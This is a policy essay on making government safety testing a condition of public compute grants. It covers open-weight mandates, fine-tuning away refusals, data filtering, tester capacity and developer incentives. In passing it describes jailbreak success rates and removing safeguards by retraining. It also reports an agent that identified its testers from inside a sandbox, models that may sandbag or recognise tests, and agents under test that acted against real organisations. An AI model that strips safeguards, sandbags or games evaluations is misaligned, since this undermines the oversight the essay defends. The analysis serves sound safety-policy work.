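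Losing support did not stop Naver from releasing its model or bar the company from other public compute. In September 2026 the government chose a Naver-led consortium to build the national cybersecurity model. Naver also had less to lose than a startup, because it was one of the project's two GPU suppliers and, under the original plan, would not have received GPU support until the second half of 2026.

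The second evaluation, in August 2026, left LG, SK Telecom and Upstage in the competition. Lim Woohyeong, co-head of LG AI Research, defended a performance gain that "may appear modest", according to Asia Business Daily's *LG, SKT, and Upstage Advance in IAFM Phase 2* (2026). LG had spent the period making its model more than three times larger, which Lim said was necessary to compete with the best models abroad. Teams that face elimination every six months have to consider how evaluators will judge each use of their time. If safety is worth only about 2 points in 100, they have little reason to spend scarce GPU time on it.

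## Duties to publish and testing before release for open-weight models

K-EXAONE, LG AI Research's entry in the Korean competition, is an open-weight model. The company built it with support from a government programme that supplies GPUs, according to its *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026). Under the licence, LG can end the rights of a user who breaks the terms, and that user must then destroy every copy, but LG has no practical way to check that this has happened.

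Public compute often comes with an open-science mandate, which can conflict with a condition that developers wait for safety testing before they publish. The conflict is sharpest for open-weight models because nobody can recall published weights, while the developer of a hosted model can still restrict or withdraw it if testers find a danger after launch. Testing before release therefore matters most when developers have a duty to publish the weights.

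### What the mandates require

Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, is part of Britain's AI Research Resource. The University of Bristol, which runs it, publishes an excerpt from the terms of its government grant. Under clause 14.3, the university and its funder must make "every reasonable effort" to ensure that users "disseminate the useful results" of their research to the public. The research must not be for "private or commercial consumption or gain".

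Clause 14.3 does not specify whether a trained model is a "useful result", so a research group could argue that publishing a paper is enough. Clause 14.2 normally leaves intellectual property with whoever creates it. Clause 14.3 also sets no deadline, so a group that waited a month for a government test would not break it.

Another clause requires ethical approval before certain work begins, but a testing condition added to it would not cover users' research. The clause applies only to "the Project", which means buying and running the machine and managing access to it. The definition expressly excludes the research that users carry out on the machine.

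The government has since opened the AI Research Resource to startups and university spinouts, with access worth about £20 million a year, according to Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups*. Britain's public compute now serves academics who are expected to publish and companies that may have good commercial reasons to keep their weights private.

The European Union has moved towards stricter publication duties. Its supercomputing body, EuroHPC, supported the Large AI Grand Challenge, whose winning startups shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours in 2024. According to the announcement from LUMI, one of the two supercomputers involved, the winners were "expected" after a year to release their models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes the same terms as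 an obligation, but under either description a winner could publish its findings without releasing its model.

The 2026 successor, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, removed that choice. It offered one winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters. Cineca, an Italian supercomputing centre, lists "Open Science principles (including open weights and architecture)" among the conditions in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The EU has thus placed its firmest duty to publish on a model it hopes will outperform the state of the art.

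The winner must also comply with the EU AI Act, but that may not lead to a safety evaluation. K-EXAONE has 236 billion parameters and uses only 23 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose EUROPA's model used the same share of 400 billion parameters, or about 39 billion, and trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the total would be

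6 × 39 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is about a third of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk and requires an evaluation. A longer training run could exceed that level. A government that wants a test should still ask for one explicitly.

### Testing without the safeguards

Many of a hosted model's safeguards, such as filters and account monitoring, are outside the model. Someone who downloads the weights avoids these safeguards and can also train the model to stop refusing requests. Testers therefore need to know what the model could do after someone removes its refusals and trains it further for a harmful purpose.

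Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make a near-final version of the larger model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

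Retraining reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero without harming its general performance. On one set of biology questions, the version with safeguards scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline.

Wallace and colleagues then compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. The retrained model did slightly better than o3 on one of four biology tests, but worse on the other three and in cybersecurity. In separate tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model that could also browse the web.

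OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group concluded the model did not reach the High level in either field. The results contributed to the decision to release it. OpenAI ran most of the tests and decided how to act on the results, which is a reason to want a government tester. The comparison with other open models may have overstated the added risk, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models.

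LG reported much less for K-EXAONE. The model scored 89.9 on WildJailbreak, a test of resistance to harmful prompts, and 96.1 on a Korean safety benchmark LG designed. Both scores are for the model with its refusals intact. South Korea's government testers did not evaluate the model before release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* reported in August 2026 that the Korean AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 models, none of them before release.

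### Removing dangerous material from training data

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous information by removing documents about it before pre-training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, leaving one data set unfiltered and removing documents related to biological threats from the others. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used in training.

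The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of biology test and showed no measurable loss in unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas attackers could usually undo existing safeguards within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on harmless text weakened the other safeguards in the study but did not restore the filtered knowledge. Many people fine-tune open models for innocent reasons, and filtering makes them less likely to remove the protection by accident.

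The models were small, however, and the questions tested harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtered models also answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so an internet search tool could supply some of what the filter removed. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

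Each fine-tuning attack also took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, far less computing time than OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could afford. Filtering made the knowledge harder to restore, but the experiment does not establish how well filtering would work against an attacker with a million dollars.

Partial filtering of training data may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related data sets before training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model trained without this reduction, and found no clear difference in biology performance. A model can presumably learn many of the same facts from the half that remains.

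In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot reported a larger effect in cybersecurity. Removing cyberattack material from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web. This doubled the failure rate, but the model still scored well above its predecessor's 33%. One likely reason it retained most of its hacking ability is that hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skills, which the developer wants to keep. Much of the knowledge needed to work with pathogens is more specialised, and so easier to separate from the rest of the data.

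Testers need to measure how much ability a model retains in each field after its training data has been filtered, then try to restore the rest by fine-tuning the model and supplying it with documents. Filtering alone should earn a developer little credit. These tests are less important for a model that will stay behind an API, because its developer can control who fine-tunes it and which tools it uses.

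### How the Apertus developers tested their model

Apertus is a family of open models built mainly by two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The developers train it on Alps, a public supercomputer. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest versions, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The project publishes the weights, training data, code and training recipe, and its licence permits commercial use.

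The developers reviewed every release candidate by hand and could block its release. They checked whether the model would be useful for making weapons, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, or for child sexual abuse. They also made a version of each candidate with the refusals removed and let outside testers examine it before release.

The cyber testers were Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, and the Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the Swiss government's defence procurement agency. A state body therefore helped test a publicly trained model before its weights became available, but the developers themselves organised the review and decided whether to release the model.

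Xu and colleagues wrote that the main defence against malicious use was the models' limited capability, and did not present refusals as strong protection. In one benchmark, the smaller model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5% when testers used human-written jailbreaks. The larger model scored 56.7% on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, close to the 57.1% scored by Meta's Llama 3.3, which had been available since 2024.

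That comparison is reassuring, but the benchmark is a rough measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer correctly answered 46% of its biology questions. The manual review is probably better evidence, and the developers offer the report on request. They do not publish the detailed criteria, which could help someone trying to misuse a model.

Full openness also gives testers more versions to examine. The Apertus project publishes checkpoints, or saved copies of a model, from several stages of training. After an early stage of fine-tuning, the smaller model refused 3.6% of a set of mostly harmless requests that sound suspicious, while the final version refused 81.5%. A user who dislikes the refusals can download the earlier checkpoint. A testing condition should therefore cover every set of weights the recipient intends to publish.

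### The case for open release

Supporters of open models have a strong case when the public has paid for the computing. Publishing the model lets other researchers check the work and build on it without paying for the same training again. In Apertus's case, they can compare the developers' statements with the data and code. With a hosted model, they see only its answers and whatever the company chooses to disclose.

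Xu and colleagues argue that language models are becoming infrastructure and that public, open models offer an alternative to dependence on a few providers. Organisations can run them on their own machines, keep control of their data, and keep access if a provider changes its terms or a government intervenes. On this view, it is an advantage that nobody can withdraw an open model. When Anthropic suspended its two models in June 2026, its customers lost access, while a company running downloaded weights would have kept working.

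Public projects can serve people whom commercial developers have little reason to serve. Apertus's first version trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. In a blind comparison, people gave the smaller Apertus 1.5 model 77.1% for translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, which is one of Switzerland's national languages. A larger European model, EuroLLM 22B, scored 3.5%. Open weights let speakers of other small languages make similar improvements without waiting for a company to do it.

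Openness also helps safety research. Outside researchers can inspect a model's inner workings and, if developers release intermediate checkpoints, study when an unsafe behaviour first appears. A tool for detecting false statements failed on Apertus until researchers traced the problem to unusually large signals inside the model. This led the developers to reconsider part of the training process. O'Brien and colleagues released their own filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study the effects of filtering.

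Finally, supporters can argue that a government test may delay useful work while doing little to reduce the danger. If similar models are already available, holding back one more protects almost nobody. A delay may hurt a small university team more than a large company, especially if researchers need the model for a thesis or conference paper. After release, thousands of independent users can look for flaws that a few government testers missed.

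Most of these arguments support release without requiring it on a particular day, so they are compatible with a wait of a few weeks if the wait has a fixed limit. The main disagreement arises when testers find a serious danger. Scrutiny after release may also reveal it, but too late to stop people from copying the weights. The argument about existing models then matters most, because it concerns how much harm the release would add.

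### Ways to meet both duties

The simplest solution is to test first and publish afterwards. The same government often sets both duties, so it can specify their order. A contract could require the developer to submit its weights for testing, then publish them within a fixed period after the test. It should also set a testing deadline, after which the developer may publish even if testing is unfinished. Otherwise an understaffed testing body could delay release indefinitely, which would amount to a veto the developer never accepted.

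Under staged release, the developer might first offer the model through an API, then give the weights to selected researchers, and finally publish them. The public compute provider could host the early version, as Heim and Anderljung suggested in 2022. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing the degree of openness on a risk assessment, and finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release advanced models openly.

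Hosting can reveal ordinary failures and attempts at misuse. It reveals less about what people could do by retraining the weights, so it cannot replace the worst-case test. Giving the weights to selected researchers also risks a leak. Meta limited access to its first Llama model to selected researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later.

A developer could instead publish its methods and keep the weights private. This would have met the terms of the Large AI Grand Challenge and might satisfy the clause on Isambard-AI, but it would not meet the open-weights requirement of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. It would also exclude many of the people public compute is supposed to help. Pre-training the first Apertus models used roughly 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, or about 9 million GPU-hours if each GPU draws 560 watts, as Xu and colleagues assume. Most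 universities could not afford to repeat that training using the published methods.

Publishing methods without weights would therefore give up a lot as a general rule, but it is a sensible fallback if testers find a serious danger. The developer could also leave out harmful details. Wallace and colleagues described their experiments in broad terms and did not release the retrained models. An open-science mandate should allow such material, including details of the tests, to be withheld.

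The least burdensome option is to exempt models below a stated level of capability. Many university projects produce models much weaker than those already available, and testers could identify them with a short test. Apertus would be a good candidate for exemption if the manual review was consistent with its benchmark scores. Exempting such models would save testers time and let most academics publish as freely as usual.

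The level that triggers a full test should not depend only on the best open model available. If testers ignore improvements of less than five points, five successive models could each improve on the last by four, raising the best available score by 20 points without triggering a full test. A fixed level prevents this, but once several available models are well above it, delaying another similar model has little benefit, and the government should revise the level.

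A good contract could combine these approaches. Models that passed the short test would go straight to publication, and the others would undergo a full test with a fixed end date. The developer would withhold weights only if the full test found a serious danger that existing open models did not already pose.

### Leaving open-weight models out of US testing

The White House has considered a much broader exemption. On 4 August 2026 it met executives from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies to discuss its voluntary cybersecurity tests. According to Money Today, the participants discussed exempting open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, from the tests. TechCentral.ie also describes the framework as covering only closed models.

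Neither outlet explained the exclusion, but there is a plausible argument for it. The open models that Wallace and colleagues used for comparison in 2025 all came from Chinese developers, who have little reason to join an American testing scheme. Testing only American open models could delay them while their Chinese competitors remained available. The Trump administration has also encouraged American companies to publish open models, and may not want to make that harder.

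Still, the exclusion leaves out the models for which early warning is most useful. With an open-weight model, the period before release is the only time operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems while access to the model is limited.

A testing condition on public compute should therefore include open-weight models, even if the voluntary framework does not. The argument about foreign competition is weaker here because the recipient receives valuable computing power in exchange for delaying release.

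## Whether government testers could do the work

Testers would have more work if a testing condition covered open-weight or distilled models, or required retesting after updates. The testing bodies are small, and the British and American ones already examine the largest companies' unreleased models.

### Staff, budgets and models tested

Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest government testing institute. Its *About* page lists funding of £66 million a year, or roughly $84 million, and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI has about $15 million. According to IFP, Congress provided $10 million of that for the 2026 financial year, and the rest is half of a two-year federal loan. IFP calculates that CAISI would get $850 million if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does.

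Estimates of the staffing gap differ. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Edaily's figures, 200 for the British institute and 34 for CAISI, imply a ratio of nearly six to one. The lower estimate may count only technical staff.

The British institute had tested 16 models by January 2025, including at least three frontier models before they launched, according to TIME. By the end of that year it had tested over 30, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the institute's annual review. That is about 15 a year, though its staff also do a lot of research. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

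The Korean AI Safety Institute had completed 42 evaluations by August 2026, or about two a month since it opened. If it had six evaluators throughout, the number Edaily reported, they spent about three person-months on each model. This is a respectable pace for such a small group, but all of the tests came after release. Money Today reported that South Korea has no legal or institutional channel for giving testers a model before release, and the science ministry did not answer when asked whether it would create one.

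The ministry defended the institute by pointing to its openness. It said few governments publish evaluations of commercial models, and Britain had published only two, both joint projects with the United States. That count leaves out the 2026 reports by Britain's AI Security Institute on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. South Korea's example was its evaluation of a model from the internet company Kakao. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* covered that evaluation in December 2025.

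A contract for public GPUs could give government testers the channel they now lack, without a new law, because the recipient would agree to hand over its model. The extra work would be modest. Three teams remain in the national foundation model project. If each submitted two models a year and the cybersecurity consortium submitted one, a single testing team could complete the seven three-week tests in 21 weeks, less than half the year.

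The European Commission has relied more on outside help. Its AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also wrote guidance and promoted the use of AI, which left far fewer people to test models. That year the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help the office assess dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

### An illustration of the queue

Suppose a testing condition brings in 80 models a year and each test occupies one team for three weeks. These numbers are invented, although three weeks is the middle of the range in the UK institute's 2024 pilot scheme. The tests would take 240 team-weeks a year. If each team can test for 48 weeks a year, the work would fully occupy five teams.

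Five teams would still fall behind. Developers finish models at irregular times and some tests overrun, so a team may have nothing to do one week and three models waiting the next. It cannot recover the idle week. A standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a test starts:

wait = P × S ÷ (c − a),

where P is the chance that a new model finds every team busy, S is the length of a test, c is the number of teams, and a is the number of teams the work would occupy full-time. Here S is three weeks and a is five. With six teams, P is about 0.59, so the average wait is 0.59 × 3 ÷ 1, or about 1.8 weeks.

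| Teams | Share of time busy | Average wait before a test starts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 6 | 83% | 12 days |
| 7 | 71% | 3 days |
| 8 | 63% | 1 day |

The formula assumes that models arrive at random and that test lengths vary widely. If every test took exactly three weeks, the waits would be about half as long.

Waits lengthen sharply as spare capacity, c − a, approaches zero. If the six teams received 90 models instead of 80, the average wait would rise from 1.8 weeks to 6.7. Even at 80 models, a 12-day wait followed by a 21-day test takes 33 days, so if a contract gave testers 30 days from submission, they would often miss the deadline.

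Testers would also need a long time to catch up after an interruption. When the British institute discovered in 2026 that agents under test had acted against real organisations, it ended the tests and quarantined the environments. Later that day it disabled all access to the models involved, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. If six teams stopped for four weeks, about seven models would be waiting, which is 20 weeks of work for one team. The six teams together have only one team's worth of spare time, so clearing the backlog would take about 20 weeks.

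Six teams of five would require 30 technical staff. IFP puts the full cost of a technical post at about $350,000 a year, so the staff alone would cost about $10.5 million a year. CAISI could not do this at its present size without dropping most of its current work. The British institute could, but only by moving up to 30% of its technical staff off other work.

### How triage changes the load

The government could test only some of the 80 models in full. The table compares several ways of choosing which ones, again with invented numbers. It assumes that 8 models exceed a compute threshold, 16 are in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity or biology, and 2 are in both groups. A short automated screening takes half a team-week.

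| Rule | Full tests | Team-weeks a year | Teams needed with no spare time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model | 80 | 240 | 5.0 |
| Compute: test models above the threshold | 8 | 24 | 0.5 |
| Field: test models in sensitive fields | 16 | 48 | 1.0 |
| Capability: screen every model and test the 20 highest scorers | 20 | 100 | 2.1 |
| Combined: test the 22 models that meet the compute or field rule, screen the other 58 and test 6 of those | 28 | 113 | 2.4 |

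The compute rule saves the most work but misses small, specialised models. The combined rule covers many of them and still cuts the work by more than half. Three teams could do the remaining work with about a fifth of their time to spare.

Retesting could use up that spare time. If each of the 28 fully tested models later had an update that needed a week's examination, the total would rise to 141 of the 144 team-weeks that three teams can supply. A contract that required retesting too readily could cause long delays even if the government chose the original models carefully.

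A shortage of specialists may limit testing more than a shortage of teams. A full test needs people who understand cyberattacks, biology and autonomous behaviour, and an institute with one biologist cannot run three biology tests at once. Public programmes can also cause a rush of tests by giving every recipient the same deadline. Staggering the deadlines would take little effort and shorten the queue.

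### Room to grow

American officials agree that CAISI needs more money. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science adviser, told a House hearing in January that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presented a request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. The same request would cut total funding for laboratory programmes at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, from $844 million to $729 million. By June the House had proposed slightly less for the laboratories, and Congress had not settled the final figure.

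What IFP calls a limited CAISI would cost $26 million and run basic evaluations of new models for the most serious risks. A budget of $28 million would pay for slightly more than that. IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. That estimate covers CAISI's existing duties, so tests for recipients of public compute would cost extra.

Developing tests and standards accounts for $24.6 million of IFP's larger estimate, compared with $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running the tests. IFP expects tests to last many years before needing major updates. This seems optimistic for cybersecurity, where the AI Security Institute found that the length of the tasks models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded the trend. A test that is hard today may soon be too easy to distinguish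 strong models from each other.

IFP bases its estimate on a government salary of about $195,000 and thinks CAISI would have to pay senior researchers above the normal federal ceiling to compete with industry. Higher pay will not solve every hiring problem, because NIST also requires US citizenship and in-person work at offices in Washington or San Francisco, according to its recruitment page. These rules make sense for staff who handle classified material, but they exclude many of the people who know how to test AI models.

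CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Transformer reported that the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April after four days. The administration appointed Chris Fall later that month, but he resigned in July, leaving NIST's director as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In November, ABC News reported that the "tiny" division still had no permanent leader. A large increase in testing would be hard to plan in these conditions.

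### Whether the tests would be good enough

A government could keep up with the queue by making its tests too shallow. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the British institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A rushed tester who gives a model little compute may underestimate what it can do. IFP sets compute at only 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, which may be too little for such tests.

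Britain has prepared better for this expense. The AI Security Institute can use its guaranteed share of the AI Research Resource for model evaluation, and DSIT lets it decide how to divide the capacity. That capacity will help much more with models trained on public compute, whose weights are already on the state's machines and could be tested there, than with closed models, which testers usually query on the developer's computers.

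A contract could also set aside part of each grant for testing. One per cent of a grant of one million GPU-hours is 10,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 100 GPUs for about four days. This would give the testers compute for each model without their having to ask for a bigger budget.

Reading the results takes time too. IFP points out that evaluators have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether the model failed because the question was faulty or succeeded by trying every possible answer. The British institute has released two tools that should help. Transect makes an agent's work easier to follow, and optstop ends a test once the result is precise enough, so that testers can use more compute where they are still uncertain.

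Models may also notice that they are being tested. In an experiment that the AI Security Institute published in April 2026, researchers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Despite their precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. The experiment measured whether an agent could discover its surroundings, and did not establish that the discovery would change its behaviour. But a model that recognised a government test could hide dangerous abilities or act more carefully than usual. The institute has also tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly.

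Secrecy makes such errors harder to find. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Officials finished the order's testing framework in August, but CAISI had not resumed publishing by November. Some details, such as test questions, should stay secret because developers could use them to train their models to pass. But publishing the methods, error rates and a short summary of each result would let outside scientists look for errors without seeing the questions.

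American testing could also be too narrow. The framework under Executive Order 14409 measures hacking ability, which is a poor guide to whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. By contrast, the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people alongside cybersecurity. A protein-design model could pass a hacking test because it cannot write code, so an American testing condition should refer to CAISI's wider work on biological and chemical risks.

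### The independence of the testers

Testers need independence from politicians as well as from developers. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the American centre. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The move might help agencies work together. But the White House also wants American companies to stay ahead, so its staff might be pressed to approve an important model quickly or to treat an out-of-favour company more harshly.

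Lending compute creates another conflict of interest. DSIT contains both the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, so a bad test result could embarrass the department that chose to support the company. The Korean science ministry has a similar conflict because it picks the teams for the national model project and oversees the country's AI Safety Institute. In its roadmap, DSIT accepts that the British institute has to work independently. A contract could support this by giving the institute, not the funding team, the final say over what its report contains.

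In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists criticised the NSA's double role in setting the classified threshold and deciding which models cross it. It proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess models. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for a government sponsor.

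Under this plan the centres would examine the evidence, and cleared federal agencies would still make the decision. The Federation compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors check cloud services before agencies use them. The centres are independent of AI developers because their agreements with their sponsors restrict other work. They also already have secure buildings and technical staff. The Federation admits that another assessor would take extra time and money but considers this manageable.

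The proposal would make technical errors easier to catch but would do less about political pressure. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which pays for much of these centres' work, so a centre might hesitate to tell its sponsor that the threshold is wrong. Publishing how often the assessors disagreed with the NSA, without naming the models, would let outsiders judge whether the check was working. The assessors would also need to work alongside the government's testers, because a 30-day window would leave little time for a second review afterwards.

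### Outside testers, shared testing and fees

Private companies can add testing capacity quickly. In October, Scale, a company that supplies data and evaluations to the AI industry, released a test called DualChem, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale built it through a partnership with the American testing centre to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It makes sense for such a company to write tests and for the government to run and mark them, because a company with customers among AI developers would have a conflict of interest if it graded their models itself.

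If outside testers are used, the testing body should choose them, because developers would tend to hire the most lenient ones. The testing body should also keep some expertise of its own, because if it contracted out all its tests, it would soon be unable to tell good work from bad.

Testing bodies in different countries could also shorten waits by sharing the work. Suppose two countries each have three teams and receive 40 models a year. If they worked separately, each model would wait an average of 4.2 weeks. If they combined their six teams into one queue, the wait would fall to 1.8 weeks with no extra staff, because an idle team in one country could test a model from the other.

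Government testers already cooperate to some extent. In July the British institute and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and an international network of testing bodies met in Seoul to compare methods. Britain has also made agreements with Australia and Germany. The British institute publishes its testing software, Inspect, so a small institute does not have to build everything from scratch.

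Joint testing of an unreleased closed model is harder, because the developer and both governments have to agree to share it. The White House's request in September to delay British tests showed that such an arrangement can fail quickly. Testing bodies that cannot share models could share test designs or accept each other's reports. A Korean developer that had passed a British biology test might then need only the Korean-language and cyber tests at home. Each government should keep enough staff to check a report that looks wrong.

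Fees could pay for more testers. A team of five working for three weeks would cost about $140,000, based on IFP's staff costs and its allowances for overheads, contractors and compute. This is about a tenth of the value of the largest grant a British startup can receive, and it could exceed the value of a small university grant. Charging these recipients would take back part of the value of the compute they were given. The same charge would be negligible for a company that leases a federal site for a data centre.

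American drug regulation offers a precedent. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration, which uses them to hire reviewers and in return aims to decide by target dates. Critics worry that a regulator may become too friendly with the companies that fund it. A fixed fee, paid into a common fund whatever the result, would reduce that risk because developers could not threaten to take their business to another tester.

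For universities and startups, the body that lends the compute could pay for testing. IFP notes that the US Economy Act lets one federal agency buy evaluation work from another, although it regards this as a stopgap and not a way to fund CAISI. The arrangement would suit a testing condition well, because an agency that gave out 20 grants could buy 20 tests at the start, for about $2.8 million, and the testers would know how many people to hire before the models arrived.

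## Whether developers would accept the bargain

Even if the government pays for the test, a developer pays in lost time, in secrets and in the risk of bad news. It should accept public compute with a testing condition if

V + T > D + C + p × A,

where V is the value of the compute to the developer, T is the value of any trust it gains from the test, D is the cost of delay, C is the cost of disclosure, p is the probability of an adverse finding and A is what that finding would cost.

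A developer weighing the bargain should count only what the contract would change. A company that already gives government testers a month with each new model would lose little extra time by promising to continue, and it would gain little extra trust.

### A startup and Anthropic

A British startup can receive up to one million GPU-hours. The price of a GPU-hour depends on the chip and the length of the rental. South Korea's plan to rent 1,000 GPUs for half a year for $21 million works out to about $4.80 per GPU-hour, while Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate for large training runs implies about $1.40. At $3, a price between the two, the largest grant is worth $3 million.

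Suppose the startup spends $400,000 a month, and a 30-day test holds up all its work. Preparing the model for the testers and paying lawyers costs another $100,000. The startup expects a 5% chance of an adverse finding, which would cost it $5 million in repairs and lost customers, and it expects no gain in trust. These costs are invented, but they are meant to be on the high side for a small company. In millions of dollars, the comparison is

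3 + 0 > 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.75,

so the startup should accept. It would come out ahead even if the test took six months.

The answer depends more on what happens after a bad result. If the startup were worth $50 million and an adverse finding would destroy it, the expected cost of a finding would rise from $250,000 to $2.5 million. The total cost would then be $3 million, equal to the value of the grant. A startup could reasonably accept the grant if testing only produced information, but refuse it if it came with a veto over release.

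Anthropic's position is very different. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in $3 million in less than half an hour.

A month's delay to a new model would cost much less than a month's revenue, because customers would keep paying for the older models and some would buy the new one later. But if Anthropic lost even 5% of a month's revenue, that would be about $280 million, and the government would have to offer more than 90 million GPU-hours to make up for it. The lost profit would be smaller, since serving fewer customers takes less computing. Even if only a tenth of the lost revenue would have been profit, the delay would still cost about nine times as much as the grant is worth.

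Anthropic already submits most of its models for testing, so a contract might add no delay. But Anthropic could no longer skip a test, as it did in Britain with Claude Mythos 5.1. The freedom to do so is probably worth more than $3 million to a company with close competitors.

### Demand for British compute

Startups want the GPU-hours. In June 2026 the British government doubled the computing power available to them. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. At $3 each, those hours would cost about $200 million. The applicants wanted to build frontier models, cybersecurity tools and drug discovery platforms, among other things.

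None of this shows that developers would accept testing. Sovereign AI lists due diligence and compliance with the law, including copyright law, as the conditions of the offer. It assesses applicants on their strategic relevance to Britain, growth prospects, research quality and ambition, and need for compute. The companies that applied therefore had no reason to weigh the drawbacks of a government test.

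Some applicants would probably have hesitated, given the size of their requests. The average request was about 335,000 GPU-hours, worth roughly $1 million. With the costs in the example, a startup would accept the testing condition only if it received at least 250,000 GPU-hours. An average applicant would therefore gain slightly by accepting, while one that wanted 100,000 GPU-hours would do better to rent them. Because a smaller grant does not make testing cheaper, applying the same condition to every grant would drive away the smallest projects first.

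Startups may also value the grant at more than its market price. A startup worth $50 million that sold shares to raise $3 million to buy computing power would give up about 6% of the company. Sovereign AI also offers investment, help with visa costs and up to £100 million in research contracts for small and medium-sized companies. An applicant that hopes to sell software to the health service or the armed forces may accept a test to stay on good terms with a future customer.

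The government could find out whether developers would accept testing by announcing it as a condition before the next round of applications for computing power, then comparing those applications with the ones from the first round. A drop in applications from companies working on cybersecurity or biology would be more informative than a drop in the total, because testers would most want to see those companies' models.

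### Why large developers agree to tests

The leading American developers accept government testing without receiving compute in return, so they must see other benefits. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues that the British and American testing bodies and the agencies they work with have national-security knowledge that companies lack. Microsoft also expects the work to build public trust in advanced AI.

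Another benefit is political. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the May 2026 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI were "a form of political insurance". But he pointed out that taking part in the American centre's evaluations did not stop the Pentagon from designating Anthropic a security risk. It did not prevent the June export controls either. A developer that agreed to testing in the hope of better treatment would therefore have to put a low value on T.

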